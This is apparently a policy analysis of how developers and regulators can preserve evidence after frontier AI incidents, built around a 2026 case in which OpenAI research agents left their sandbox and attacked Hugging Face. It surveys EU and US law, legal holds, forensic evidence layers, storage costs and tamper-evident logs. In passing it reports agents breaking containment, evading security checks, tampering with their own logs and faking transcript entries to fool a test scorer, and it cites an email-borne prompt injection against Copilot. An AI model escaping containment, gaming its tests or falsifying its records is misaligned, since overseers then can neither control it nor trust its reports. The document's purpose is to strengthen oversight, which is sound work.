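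Signatories to the code also commit to keeping documentation of all the relevant information they gathered about an incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. They commit to keeping descriptions of a model's architecture, integration into other systems, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

Because the code refers to information "gathered", it would arguably have required OpenAI to keep the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack that it collected first, but would not clearly have protected the many more that it found only in a later search. A company that investigates superficially therefore has to keep less.

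A five-year retention period may also be too short for the Commission's purposes. The Commission can fine a provider within five years of the conduct, but steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A signatory could delete its incident file in the sixth year, while the Commission could still fine it.

### Whether the EU rules reach an internal model

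The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is probably outside these rules. Article 55 applies once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Recital 97 of the Act, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), supports that reading because it excludes models that a company uses before release only for research, development or prototyping.

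The European Commission's *Recital 115* describes the duty as covering serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which could suggest that the duty applies before release. But recitals explain a law and can't extend its binding articles, and this one may only refer to companies that continue developing a model after releasing it.

The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The code applies when a signatory's model leads "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach, and its definition of a model includes versions running with few or no safeguards. Sol would therefore be covered even though OpenAI had switched off safety filters for the test. OpenAI probably had to report Sol's part in the attack within five days of 20 July, when it learned that its agents were responsible. Sol ran few of the agents, so a report limited to it could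 omit most of the attack, but that omission would be hard to defend because the code calls for the full chain of events.

### The Commission's powers to demand access and order retention

The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, under *Article 92*, access to the model itself, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

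These powers came into use on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, and the implementing regulation followed on 10 August. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires a provider to keep a model for the Commission to examine later. If the provider has already deleted the checkpoint that was running during an incident, the Commission can only inspect another one.

The regulation could also complicate the chain of custody. The Commission may tell a provider to turn off logging that would record what the Commission's inspectors do with the model. This stops the provider from learning what the inspectors are looking for, but it also removes the provider's record of what they did to the evidence, so someone else would have to keep that record.

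The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. But it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A risk that a company will delete evidence does not obviously meet that test.

Article 75a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus recently added, is the nearest thing in EU law to an incident hold. It lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. The text doesn't require an open investigation first. During an inspection in the EU, officials can also copy records and seal premises or files.

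The power to order retention applies to AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These include most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would cover ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The power does not clearly extend to an internal test of an unreleased model. The AI Office must also learn of an incident in time to use it, which would have been difficult on 6 July, when OpenAI's own leaders had not heard of the message board.

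Ignoring a retention order can lead to the standard fine. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for offences such as refusing an inspection, but the list does not mention retention orders. Daily penalties would suit these orders well because they would give a company that is still deleting records a reason to stop immediately.

### State and federal law in the United States

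California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315. All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

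These laws give investigators very little evidence. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a report requires little more than the date and a short summary. SB 53 requires developers that redact parts of a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but developers have no comparable duty to keep the transcripts behind an incident report.

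Even the duty to report may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

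Arnold and Llerena, writing in July before METR's report, thought each part of this definition was open to argument. The evidence of deception is stronger now, since agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and some put false entries in their own transcripts, though apparently to fool the test's scorer. The greater risk of catastrophe is still hard to prove for an attack that injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular, because officials may need the details of an incident to decide whether the company had to report it.

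One advantage of the state laws over the EU's is that their definition of an incident does not depend on whether the developer has released the model, so an incident involving an internal model can trigger a report. A legislator could add a preservation clause without rewriting the scope of the law.

Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, but the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to keep data about major cyberattacks that they have to report. The Act leaves the details to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. In a 2024 draft rule, CISA proposed that companies start preserving evidence once they reasonably believe an attack has occurred, and keep it for two years after their latest required report. The evidence would include relevant log entries and traces left on machines.

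That is close to what an AI duty would need. But the statute binds the company that suffers an attack, which in July 2026 was mainly Hugging Face. If OpenAI counted as a critical infrastructure company, the statute could apply to it for its agents' takeover of its own systems, but not for their attack on someone else.

Proposals for AI have focused on testing and publication. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme for advanced models and require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The programme could give the government useful evidence from before an incident, but the bill does not set up incident investigations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do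 and what the agents did.

### Legal holds

A legal hold, also called a litigation hold, is an instruction to stop destroying records that may matter in a legal dispute. The duty behind it applies to almost any company and any kind of record, unlike the AI laws. In England and Wales, it starts as soon as litigation is contemplated and lasts until the case ends, according to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026). In the main business courts, a party must suspend deletion of relevant records, notify current and former employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to stop contractors from destroying records they hold for it.

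English court rules define a document as "anything in which information of any description is recorded". The law firm Lewis Silkin concludes that this could include prompts, outputs, chat histories and system logs. Model weights would plausibly fit too. The firm knew of no English case on how the duty to preserve documents applies to generative AI.

Automatic deletion is a breach if it continues after the duty to preserve documents has begun. In *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a company permanently lost documents under its normal retention policy because an in-house lawyer, unfamiliar with English procedure, had not put a hold on deletion. If a loss harms the other side, English courts can order the party responsible to pay costs or to try to recover the data. They can also assume that the missing records would have hurt that party's case, and in serious cases throw out its claim or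 defence. In one employment case, the tribunal struck out a claim for compensation because the claimant had destroyed evidence on a phone and in a notebook.

In US federal courts, a party must start preserving evidence when it can reasonably anticipate litigation. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The most severe sanctions, such as deciding the case against that party, require a finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet opened.

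These sanctions are a serious deterrent, but the duty can start too late, because a company can innocently keep deleting records until it understands what has happened. A court might well accept that nobody at OpenAI was expecting a lawsuit on 6 July. That would have been very hard to argue by 20 July, once the company knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The duty had probably begun before the attorneys general sent their letter and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. So a legal hold would probably have covered the compromised machines that OpenAI erased after discovering its agents' role, but not the first message board.

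A legal hold protects evidence for the parties to a dispute. If they settle, the duty to preserve it ends, and the company can resume deleting records that the public or another government never saw.

### The 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and the suit became part of a larger copyright case in the federal court in Manhattan. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output log data it would otherwise delete, including logs of ChatGPT's answers, and to keep it separate from other data. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a right to have erased under privacy laws.

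OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider or narrow the order, and she refused within days. She wanted more information from the parties before deciding whether the burden was proportionate or whether a sample would misrepresent the full data. Preserving data first and settling these questions later is also sensible for an AI incident, because a court can lift an unnecessary preservation order but can't restore data that a company has deleted.

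OpenAI said that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers with zero data retention agreements. The order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and it could not restore logs already deleted. The parties disagreed about what OpenAI should have been keeping during those months.

The privacy conflict was serious. People who had deleted a conversation, perhaps about their health or marriage, had reason to think it would soon disappear, but OpenAI kept it on its servers because of a lawsuit those users had no part in. Keeping the logs separate lowered the risk that OpenAI would use them for something else, although it did not restore users' choice to delete them.

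On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the agreement excluded to comply with privacy law. OpenAI also agreed to continue preserving data for selected accounts, which the parties identified by their internet domains.

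Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that a business does better to offer a narrower hold, supported by figures on cost and privacy, than to refuse. They recommend building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A preservation duty for AI could require this capability in advance, so that an incident hold covers the accounts and dates involved without pausing deletion for other users.

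The European exclusion would cause more trouble after an incident than in a copyright case. Investigators looking into harm to people in France would need French logs, which such a settlement excludes. Before any incident, a drafter would have to establish a legal basis in European privacy law for keeping those logs, because a US court order alone did not settle whether they could be kept.

### Gaps in the existing rules

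A few gaps concern evidence that the laws require only in summary form or do not mention. For example, the AI Act requires technical documentation of general-purpose models to include the total computing power used in training, but not the underlying compute records. The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not, and asks signatories for data on a near miss only if it is connected to an actual incident.

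Current law is also weak on sharing evidence abroad. The AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena object that some US state laws restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of AI.

| Gap | EU law | US state AI laws | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models never placed on the market | Article 55 and the code probably do not apply | May require a report, but not preservation of the evidence | Applies once the company expects litigation |
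| Near misses | The code covers them only as patterns connected to a serious incident | Mostly excluded, since three of the four categories require harm | Rarely starts, because nobody has a claim |
| Weights and training runs | The Commission can demand access, but providers have no explicit duty to keep old checkpoints or raw training records | No duty to keep them after an incident | Probably applies if they are relevant, but weights are largely untested in court |
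| Compute records | Documentation gives training totals, not records of individual jobs | No duty to keep them after an incident | Applies only if they are relevant to the dispute |
| Foreign investigators | On-site inspections stop at the EU's borders; sharing requires a confidentiality agreement | Some laws restrict sharing | Protects evidence for the parties to the case |

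## When the duty starts, what must be kept and for how long

Existing laws mostly protect evidence only after someone has been harmed or once a company expects a lawsuit. A preservation duty therefore needs an earlier trigger, the event that starts the incident hold.

### Choosing the trigger

The duty to preserve evidence could start with actual harm, such as an injury or a break-in. It could also start with a near miss, when serious harm was possible but did not happen, or a loss of containment, when an AI system gets past a limit its operator set. For example, an agent that reaches the internet from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) has broken containment even if it does nothing online. A request from someone the incident affected could trigger the duty too.

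In the Hugging Face case, the earliest and latest of these triggers were more than two months apart. The Next Web reports that in late May an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox.

| Trigger | Event that would have met it | Start of the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of containment | An OpenAI team saw models reach the internet from their sandbox | Late May |
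| Near miss | Agents took administrator control of the package server | 5 July, if staff had recognised the danger |
| Actual harm | OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Request | State attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep the evidence | 3 August |

Only the first two dates come before OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July. The near-miss date is doubtful, because someone would have had to realize on 5 July that a server takeover could lead to something much worse.

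Loss of containment is the best main trigger because an on-call engineer can check whether an agent reached a system outside its permitted list, without predicting how much harm might follow. But this trigger misses harm that an AI system does within its permissions, such as a chatbot helping a user make a weapon. The duty therefore also has to start when someone reports actual harm or makes a justified request.

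A hold is much easier for staff than stopping their work. OpenAI did not stop its test after the alert in June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signs that the company missed or failed to act on. People under pressure to finish a test will often carry on, but OpenAI's staff could still have suspended deletion on the day of the alert and let the test run.

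A low threshold produces many holds, most of them unnecessary. Write *p* for the chance that an alarm turns out to be a serious incident, *L* for the cost of losing the evidence and *h* for the cost of a hold. A hold is worth starting when

*p* × *L* > *h*

Suppose, for illustration, that a hold costs $2,000, mostly in staff time, and that losing the evidence of a serious incident costs $2 million. Staff should then start a hold whenever the chance of a serious incident is above one in a thousand. A developer with 500 alarms a year would spend $1 million if it started a hold after every alarm. With a high threshold, it might start only five holds and spend $10,000, but it would lose $2 million each time it dismissed an alarm caused by a serious incident. The case for a low threshold depends on keeping the cost of a hold, *h*, low.

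A low threshold also makes staff tire of alarms, and managers may adjust the monitoring to produce fewer of them. Splitting the hold into two stages would help. The first stage would start automatically when monitoring detects a possible escape, and would cover only the machines, agents and dates involved. It would lapse after 30 days unless someone outside the team that ran the test confirmed it. A confirmed hold would last until investigators no longer need the evidence.

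Requests to preserve evidence need their own rules because the victim may not know which developer to ask, as Hugging Face did not at first. A victim in that position should be able to send the same request to every large developer, giving the times of the attack and the network addresses it came from. Each developer would search for those addresses and keep any matching records. Requiring these details would also make it harder for a competitor or litigant to demand a hold without good reason.

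### Why standing retention has to come first

A hold cannot recover records that are already gone, so standing retention has to last at least as long as the time between the first relevant event and the start of the hold.

According to OpenAI, the behaviour that led to the July attack emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI has quoted a message that an agent left on 12 May, 69 days before the company learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If OpenAI had deleted records after 30 days, a hold placed that day would have preserved records only from 20 June onward, and the first 39 days would have been missing.

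Thirty days is a realistic default retention period. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. The paper recommends the same general approach, in which a developer sets a default period and extends it if an incident needs further investigation. The default can be much longer for a developer's own tests, since test transcripts usually contain no private messages from customers.

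A longer retention period does not help with records that nobody created, such as the timestamps missing from OpenAI's transcripts. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, investigators can usually recover the logs of systems that serve a model to users, and the main difficulty is often whether those logs exist.

### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

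*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a developer spend the first six hours preserving evidence, before it settles on an explanation. Xiyue presents the proposal in an early-stage blog post and asks for criticism, but the reasoning is sound because the developer can reach the technical evidence fastest and has strong commercial reasons to arrive quickly at a reassuring account. Xiyue wants responders to secure logs, record the versions of the models and tests involved, record the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and keep observations separate from interpretations.

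For a compromised system, the work would go in this order:

1. Isolate the system. Cut its network connections and revoke the agents' credentials. Suspend running programs instead of shutting them down, because switching off a machine clears its memory. Turn off scheduled deletion and any tool that removes idle machines.
2. Copy whatever will disappear first, starting with memory and moving on to disks, logs and message boards. Send the copies to storage that neither the agents nor the compromised accounts can change.
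3. Record the time and hash of each copy, who made it, and which model version and settings were running. Log every containment step in the same way.
4. Repair the system once someone has checked that the copies open and are complete.

Separate storage matters because agents may interfere with their own records. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who took part in the outside investigation, notes that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to deceive the test's scorer. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test.

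In most incidents, a team that has already cut the network connections can spend half an hour copying evidence. A large server might have 2 TB of memory, which a network link that carries ten gigabits a second could copy in about 27 minutes at full speed. Many cloud services can take a snapshot of a disk faster than that.

Responders will also want to test whether they can make the model repeat the behaviour. They should do this on a separate copy, because rerunning the agent on the original machine can overwrite files and add misleading entries to the logs.

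Sometimes a developer can't wait half an hour. An agent may be damaging a hospital's systems, and the only way to stop it may be to delete the program it is running from. The duty needs an exception for continuing danger to people or to other organisations' systems, but never for the risk of bad publicity. The exception should cover only the parts that cause the danger, so a developer that has to wipe one machine can't wipe the neighbouring ones for convenience.

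A developer that uses the exception should have to write a note within 24 hours. The note would list what the developer altered or deleted, the danger it was responding to, who made the decision, and which other records might partly replace what was lost. METR would have learned from such a note whether OpenAI copied its compromised machines before erasing them. The note would also cover repairs, which the EU's rule against altering a system does not.

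### What to collect, from chip memory to training data

Digital investigators usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a principle known as the order of volatility. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* adapts this principle to AI systems. It sorts evidence into nine layers, from evidence that may vanish within a single request to evidence that lasts for years.

| Layer | Question it helps to answer | What investigators lose without it |
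|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip memory, with the model's intermediate calculations | What was the model computing at that moment? | The exact internal state, although they can largely recompute it |
| 2. The context window, the full text in front of the model | What had the model read, and what were its instructions? | The means to tell a bad instruction from a bad response |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | What did the agent send, and what came back? | A check on the agent's own record of its actions |
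| 4. Memory of the host machine | Which programs were running, and with whose credentials? | Hidden programs and keys that never reached the disk |
| 5. Serving logs | Which model version handled each request, and when? | The order of events |
| 6. The retrieval store, documents that the system searches | Did a false or planted document mislead the model? | The version of the document that the model read |
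| 7. Agents' saved traces and memory | What did the agent do over several days? | Its plans and its dealings with other agents |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | Would the same model do it again? | The ability to test the model |
| 9. Training data, code and history | Why did the model behave this way? | Evidence of the cause, such as poisoned data |

The top three layers usually survive only if a developer was recording them before the incident. The paper calls recovery of chip memory "largely aspirational" with current tools. A context window normally disappears with the request unless the serving system logs it, and traffic in transit disappears unless someone was capturing it. A drafter should therefore require developers to routinely retain the context window and tool traffic, even before an incident.

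The ranking describes how quickly evidence decays when nobody interferes with it. Agents' saved traces rank seventh, yet in July the most recent part of a transcript disappeared whenever an agent's computing environment restarted. An agent with administrator access can delete a trace as easily as a temporary file. Checkpoints can last for decades on a disk, but a developer may delete dozens in an afternoon to free up space. Responders should therefore also ask which records a person or automatic process is about to delete, and move those up the list.

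The evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to obtain. The paper imagines a financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the retrieved documents, while the model's provider has the weights and the training data. An outside regulator sees only the reported outputs until someone shares more. A duty that binds only the firm would leave investigators unable to tell whether the fault lay in a planted document or in the model's training.

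Investigators may need the full context of an incident to find its cause. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the public advisories don't establish whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different fixes. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email, the prompts passed between the assistant's components, the model's written reasoning and its outputs.

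### Settings, related models, staff messages and compute records

The duty should cover every version of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation, with the times each was in use. A developer can change a model's behaviour by changing these instructions, without changing its weights. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who had preserved only the weights would have struggled to explain this.

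It should do the same for safety filters, which block dangerous requests or outputs. OpenAI says the models in the Hugging Face attack were operating under reduced safeguards. Without the filter settings, investigators can't tell whether a filter failed or someone had switched it off. They also need the code that connects the model to its tools, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

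Change logs record what a developer altered in each version and when. They are especially useful when several changes interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company concluded that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who knew about only one of those changes could easily have judged it harmless and missed the cause.

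Checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared. If the model from March stays inside its sandbox and the model from May breaks out, investigators can concentrate on the training in between. The hold should also cover fine-tuned descendants, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose. They may have inherited the behaviour and still be in use, so the developer's list of running models has to include them. Some exist only as a small file of changes to a parent model and become useless if the parent is deleted.

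According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, use complete transcripts or test environments to reconstruct events, and interview staff. The researchers would also search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. That search matters in the July case because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, as The Next Web reports.

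METR would also find ablation tests helpful, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a leading model from scratch would be extremely expensive, but researchers could restart from a resumable checkpoint saved shortly before the model reached the suspect data. A resumable checkpoint holds the weights and the internal state of the training software.

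Investigators need staff messages to learn what people knew and why they acted as they did. Messages from 27 June would show whether OpenAI's on-call staff, when they advised that the test could continue, knew that agents were attacking other systems. Without such messages, an investigator can't tell a reasonable mistake from a decision to accept a known risk. The hold has to cover chat channels, incident tickets and the notes of people on call, and it has to require that disappearing messages be switched off. It can leave out unrelated staff conversations.

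The cloud provider should keep its own compute records, including the account behind each job and the stored software image it loaded. The developer cannot secretly edit these records, so they are a better check on its logs than records it keeps itself. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to supply this check.

### What belongs in the incident report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides information between preserved evidence, which can stay private, and incident reports, which go to a regulator and perhaps to the public.

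| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | The exact version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature and random seeds | Training methods and data, test results, safeguards, and a change log for each version |
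| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and rerunning the program with the same seed can help reproduce its output. The tool records should also show how the agent got access, for example with a user's password or through an account it created.

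Even complete logs leave out some information. If an agent works through a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots that do not show which settings the user agreed to in an earlier session. Users may still have those settings on their own computers, and the paper suggests that developers ask them to share this information voluntarily. A preservation duty could require the developer to send that request within a day or two, before the settings change.

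### What storage costs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single US region at about $0.020 per gigabyte a month. Archive storage, for data that customers rarely read, costs about $0.0012 per gigabyte a month, with a one-year minimum charge and a fee of $0.05 for each gigabyte read.

The estimates below use those list prices for one copy. They overstate the costs by about 7% because they treat a gigabyte as equal to the slightly larger unit in which Google bills. They assume that the model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), that a token takes four bytes as text, and that the large service handles 50 trillion tokens a day. They also assume that a resumable checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, because one common training method stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages. A particular company's figures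 could differ by several times.

| Evidence | Calculation | Size | Standard, per month | Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB | $40 | $2.40 |
| One resumable checkpoint | 1 trillion parameters × 14 bytes | 14 TB | $280 | $17 |
| 100 checkpoints, weights only | 100 × 2 TB | 200 TB | $4,000 | $240 |
| 1,300 agent transcripts | 1,300 × 5 million tokens × 4 bytes | 26 GB | $0.52 | $0.03 |
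| 30 days of a large service's traffic | 30 × 200 TB | 6,000 TB | $120,000 | About $88,000 |
| One year of the same traffic | 365 × 200 TB | 73,000 TB | $1.46 million | About $88,000 |

Storing the transcripts at the centre of the July investigation would cost less than a cup of coffee a month. Storing model weights is also cheap, even if the developer keeps a second copy elsewhere. Storage cost is therefore a very weak objection to an incident hold on particular agents and models.

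The objection is stronger for a large service's entire traffic. Even then, a year in archive storage costs less than 30 days in standard storage, and the minimum charge means a company saves nothing by deleting archived logs early. Reading the whole year back would cost about $3.65 million, so investigators should first choose the accounts and dates they need. The traffic figures may also be too high, because an agent's model rereads the earlier text at each step and a well-designed log can store that text just once.

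Building systems that can pause deletion selectively and keeping the stored data secure cost more than the storage itself. A copy of the weights needs strong protection even though storing it costs only $40, and storing a model known to be dangerous is itself risky.

### Why developers should keep inputs instead of activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. They can help researchers work out what the model was representing internally, but they take up far more space than the text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations take up 3.2 MB per token, or 800,000 times as much as the text. Activations for the 1,300 transcripts would fill about 20,800 TB and cost about $416,000 a month in standard storage, compared with 52 cents for the transcripts.

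Investigators can recompute most activations. Much of the randomness in a language model's behaviour comes from the choice of each next token, and a complete transcript already contains the chosen tokens. Investigators can run that text through the same weights and get nearly the same activations, without needing the model to generate the same text again.

The method requires the full input, including the hidden system prompt, and the right weights and settings. Different chips and software also round numbers differently. Tonkin and Tourte's *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* cites research in which the same machine-learning experiment gave significantly different results on different cloud platforms. The developer should therefore record the type of chip and the software versions, and keep a working copy of the software that runs the model. Rerunning a whole incident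 is harder, because websites and other agents would have to respond as they did the first time.

For a few high-risk tests, a developer could save activations for a short sample and use them to check that activations recomputed later are accurate. A general duty to keep activations would be very expensive and add little evidence.

### Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released. From November 2025, the promise also covers models in "significant internal use". It lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists, and the company calls it a "small and low-cost first step". The commentator thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the announcement went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

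Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights were to avoid giving models a reason to resist replacement, to serve users attached to older models and to allow research on those models. It also thought that models might have interests worth protecting. Although investigating incidents was not one of its reasons, the weights would be just as useful to an investigator.

The commitment is good evidence that keeping weights is feasible, and it is consistent with the storage estimate above. Keeping a model available to the public is much more expensive, because chips have to be ready to run it. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Investigators would need to run a preserved model only occasionally, so a developer could leave it in storage the rest of the time. A retired model can still be run. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but continued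 to offer it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic's commitment would be incomplete as a preservation duty. It does not define significant internal use, so an experimental model used only in tests might fall outside it. It does not mention intermediate checkpoints, filter settings or training data. It does not oblige a buyer or a liquidator to keep the weights if the company disappears. It is also voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it.

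Without such a promise, a company can later delete a shelved model unless a legal hold or a preservation duty prevents it. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* describes OpenAI's internal research model as mothballed.

### Retention periods that protect privacy

Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. A long retention period exposes every user's conversations to leaks and official demands to help investigate a few possible incidents. A broad hold can also override users' deletions, as the order in the New York Times case did. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, although the right has exceptions and there are legal grounds other than consent for processing such data.

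Setting different retention periods for different records can reduce this conflict. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money or reads material about weapons. The periods below are starting points for negotiation, and no current law sets them for AI incidents.

| Records | Standing retention | Reason |
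|---|---|---|
| System prompts, filter settings, change logs and lists of models | Ten years | They are small and contain little or no personal data |
| Weights of released models and of models in regular internal use | Ten years after last use | They are cheap to store, and investigators cannot replace them |
| Resumable checkpoints | One year after training ends, then weights only | They are useful mainly for repeating part of the training |
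| Agent transcripts from internal tests | One year | Behaviour can emerge months before it causes harm |
| Logs of agents with access to money, credentials or security tools | Six months | The risk is higher, but the logs contain users' data |
| Ordinary chats | 30 days | The privacy cost is high, and few of them will matter |
| Use by customers with zero data retention | No content; six months of times, model versions and filter decisions | Investigators can at least see that the model was in use |
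| Compute records | Five years | They are small and help to reveal missing logs |
| Staff messages about tests and incidents | Two years | They show what people knew at the time |

Training produces far more transcripts than testing, and a developer may not want to keep them all. A random sample would be enough to estimate how common a behaviour was. If agents broke out of their environment once in every thousand training runs, a sample of 100,000 runs would contain about 100 cases. The sample could miss a single decisive run, so the developer should also keep every run that its monitoring flagged.

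Personal data in training sets needs separate treatment because, if someone successfully demands the removal of their data, the developer may no longer have a complete copy of the original training data. The developer can record when it removed data, from which dataset and roughly how much. Investigators would then know that a later copy differs from the original, though they could not see the missing items.

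Once a hold begins, the company should quickly narrow it to the people and systems involved, selecting records by date, account and machine. Selecting them by apparent relevance is risky early on. OpenAI's search for signs of the Hugging Face intrusion missed most of the relevant transcripts, which would have been lost if OpenAI had then deleted everything the search didn't find. The company doesn't need to narrow the hold for test transcripts that contain no customer data.

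A hold on users' data should expire after 90 days unless someone with authority renews it in writing and explains which questions are still open. The company should store this data apart from its ordinary systems, bar staff from using it to train models, and tell the affected users unless that would harm the investigation. When the hold ends, the company should delete any data past its normal retention period and keep a short record of the deletion, so that it can tell users who ask when a conversation was deleted.

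## How to show that the evidence is complete and unaltered

Suppose a developer hands investigators a folder of transcripts and says it kept everything. The investigators have to establish that nobody changed the files after the developer collected them, that the records were accurate when they were written, and that nothing relevant is missing. Each claim needs its own proof, because a developer could prove that every file is unaltered and still have handed over only half of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes software that seals records of what AI agents do. The software guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but the paper states that completeness is not a goal.

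### Proving that nobody changed the files

An investigator who has a file's original hash can check any later copy against it. With a log of millions of entries, the investigator may want to check one entry without receiving the rest. The usual solution is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the new hashes until one remains. This hash, the root, depends on every entry in the log.

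The table shows a log with four entries. Its three-character hashes are invented; SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces 64 characters. Someone later alters entry 3 to hide a stolen password.

| Item | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: 14:02, agent 17 starts its task | 7c2 | 7c2 |
| Entry 2: 14:05, agent 17 opens the package server | e41 | e41 |
| Entry 3: 14:09, agent 17 logs in with a stolen password (altered to "agent 17 logs in") | 0b9 | **5f0** |
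| Entry 4: 14:12, agent 17 copies files | d58 | d58 |
| Entries 1 and 2 together | 93f | 93f |
| Entries 3 and 4 together | 2a6 | **b83** |
| Root | c17 | **48e** |

Anyone who wrote down the root c17 before the change can tell that the log is different now.

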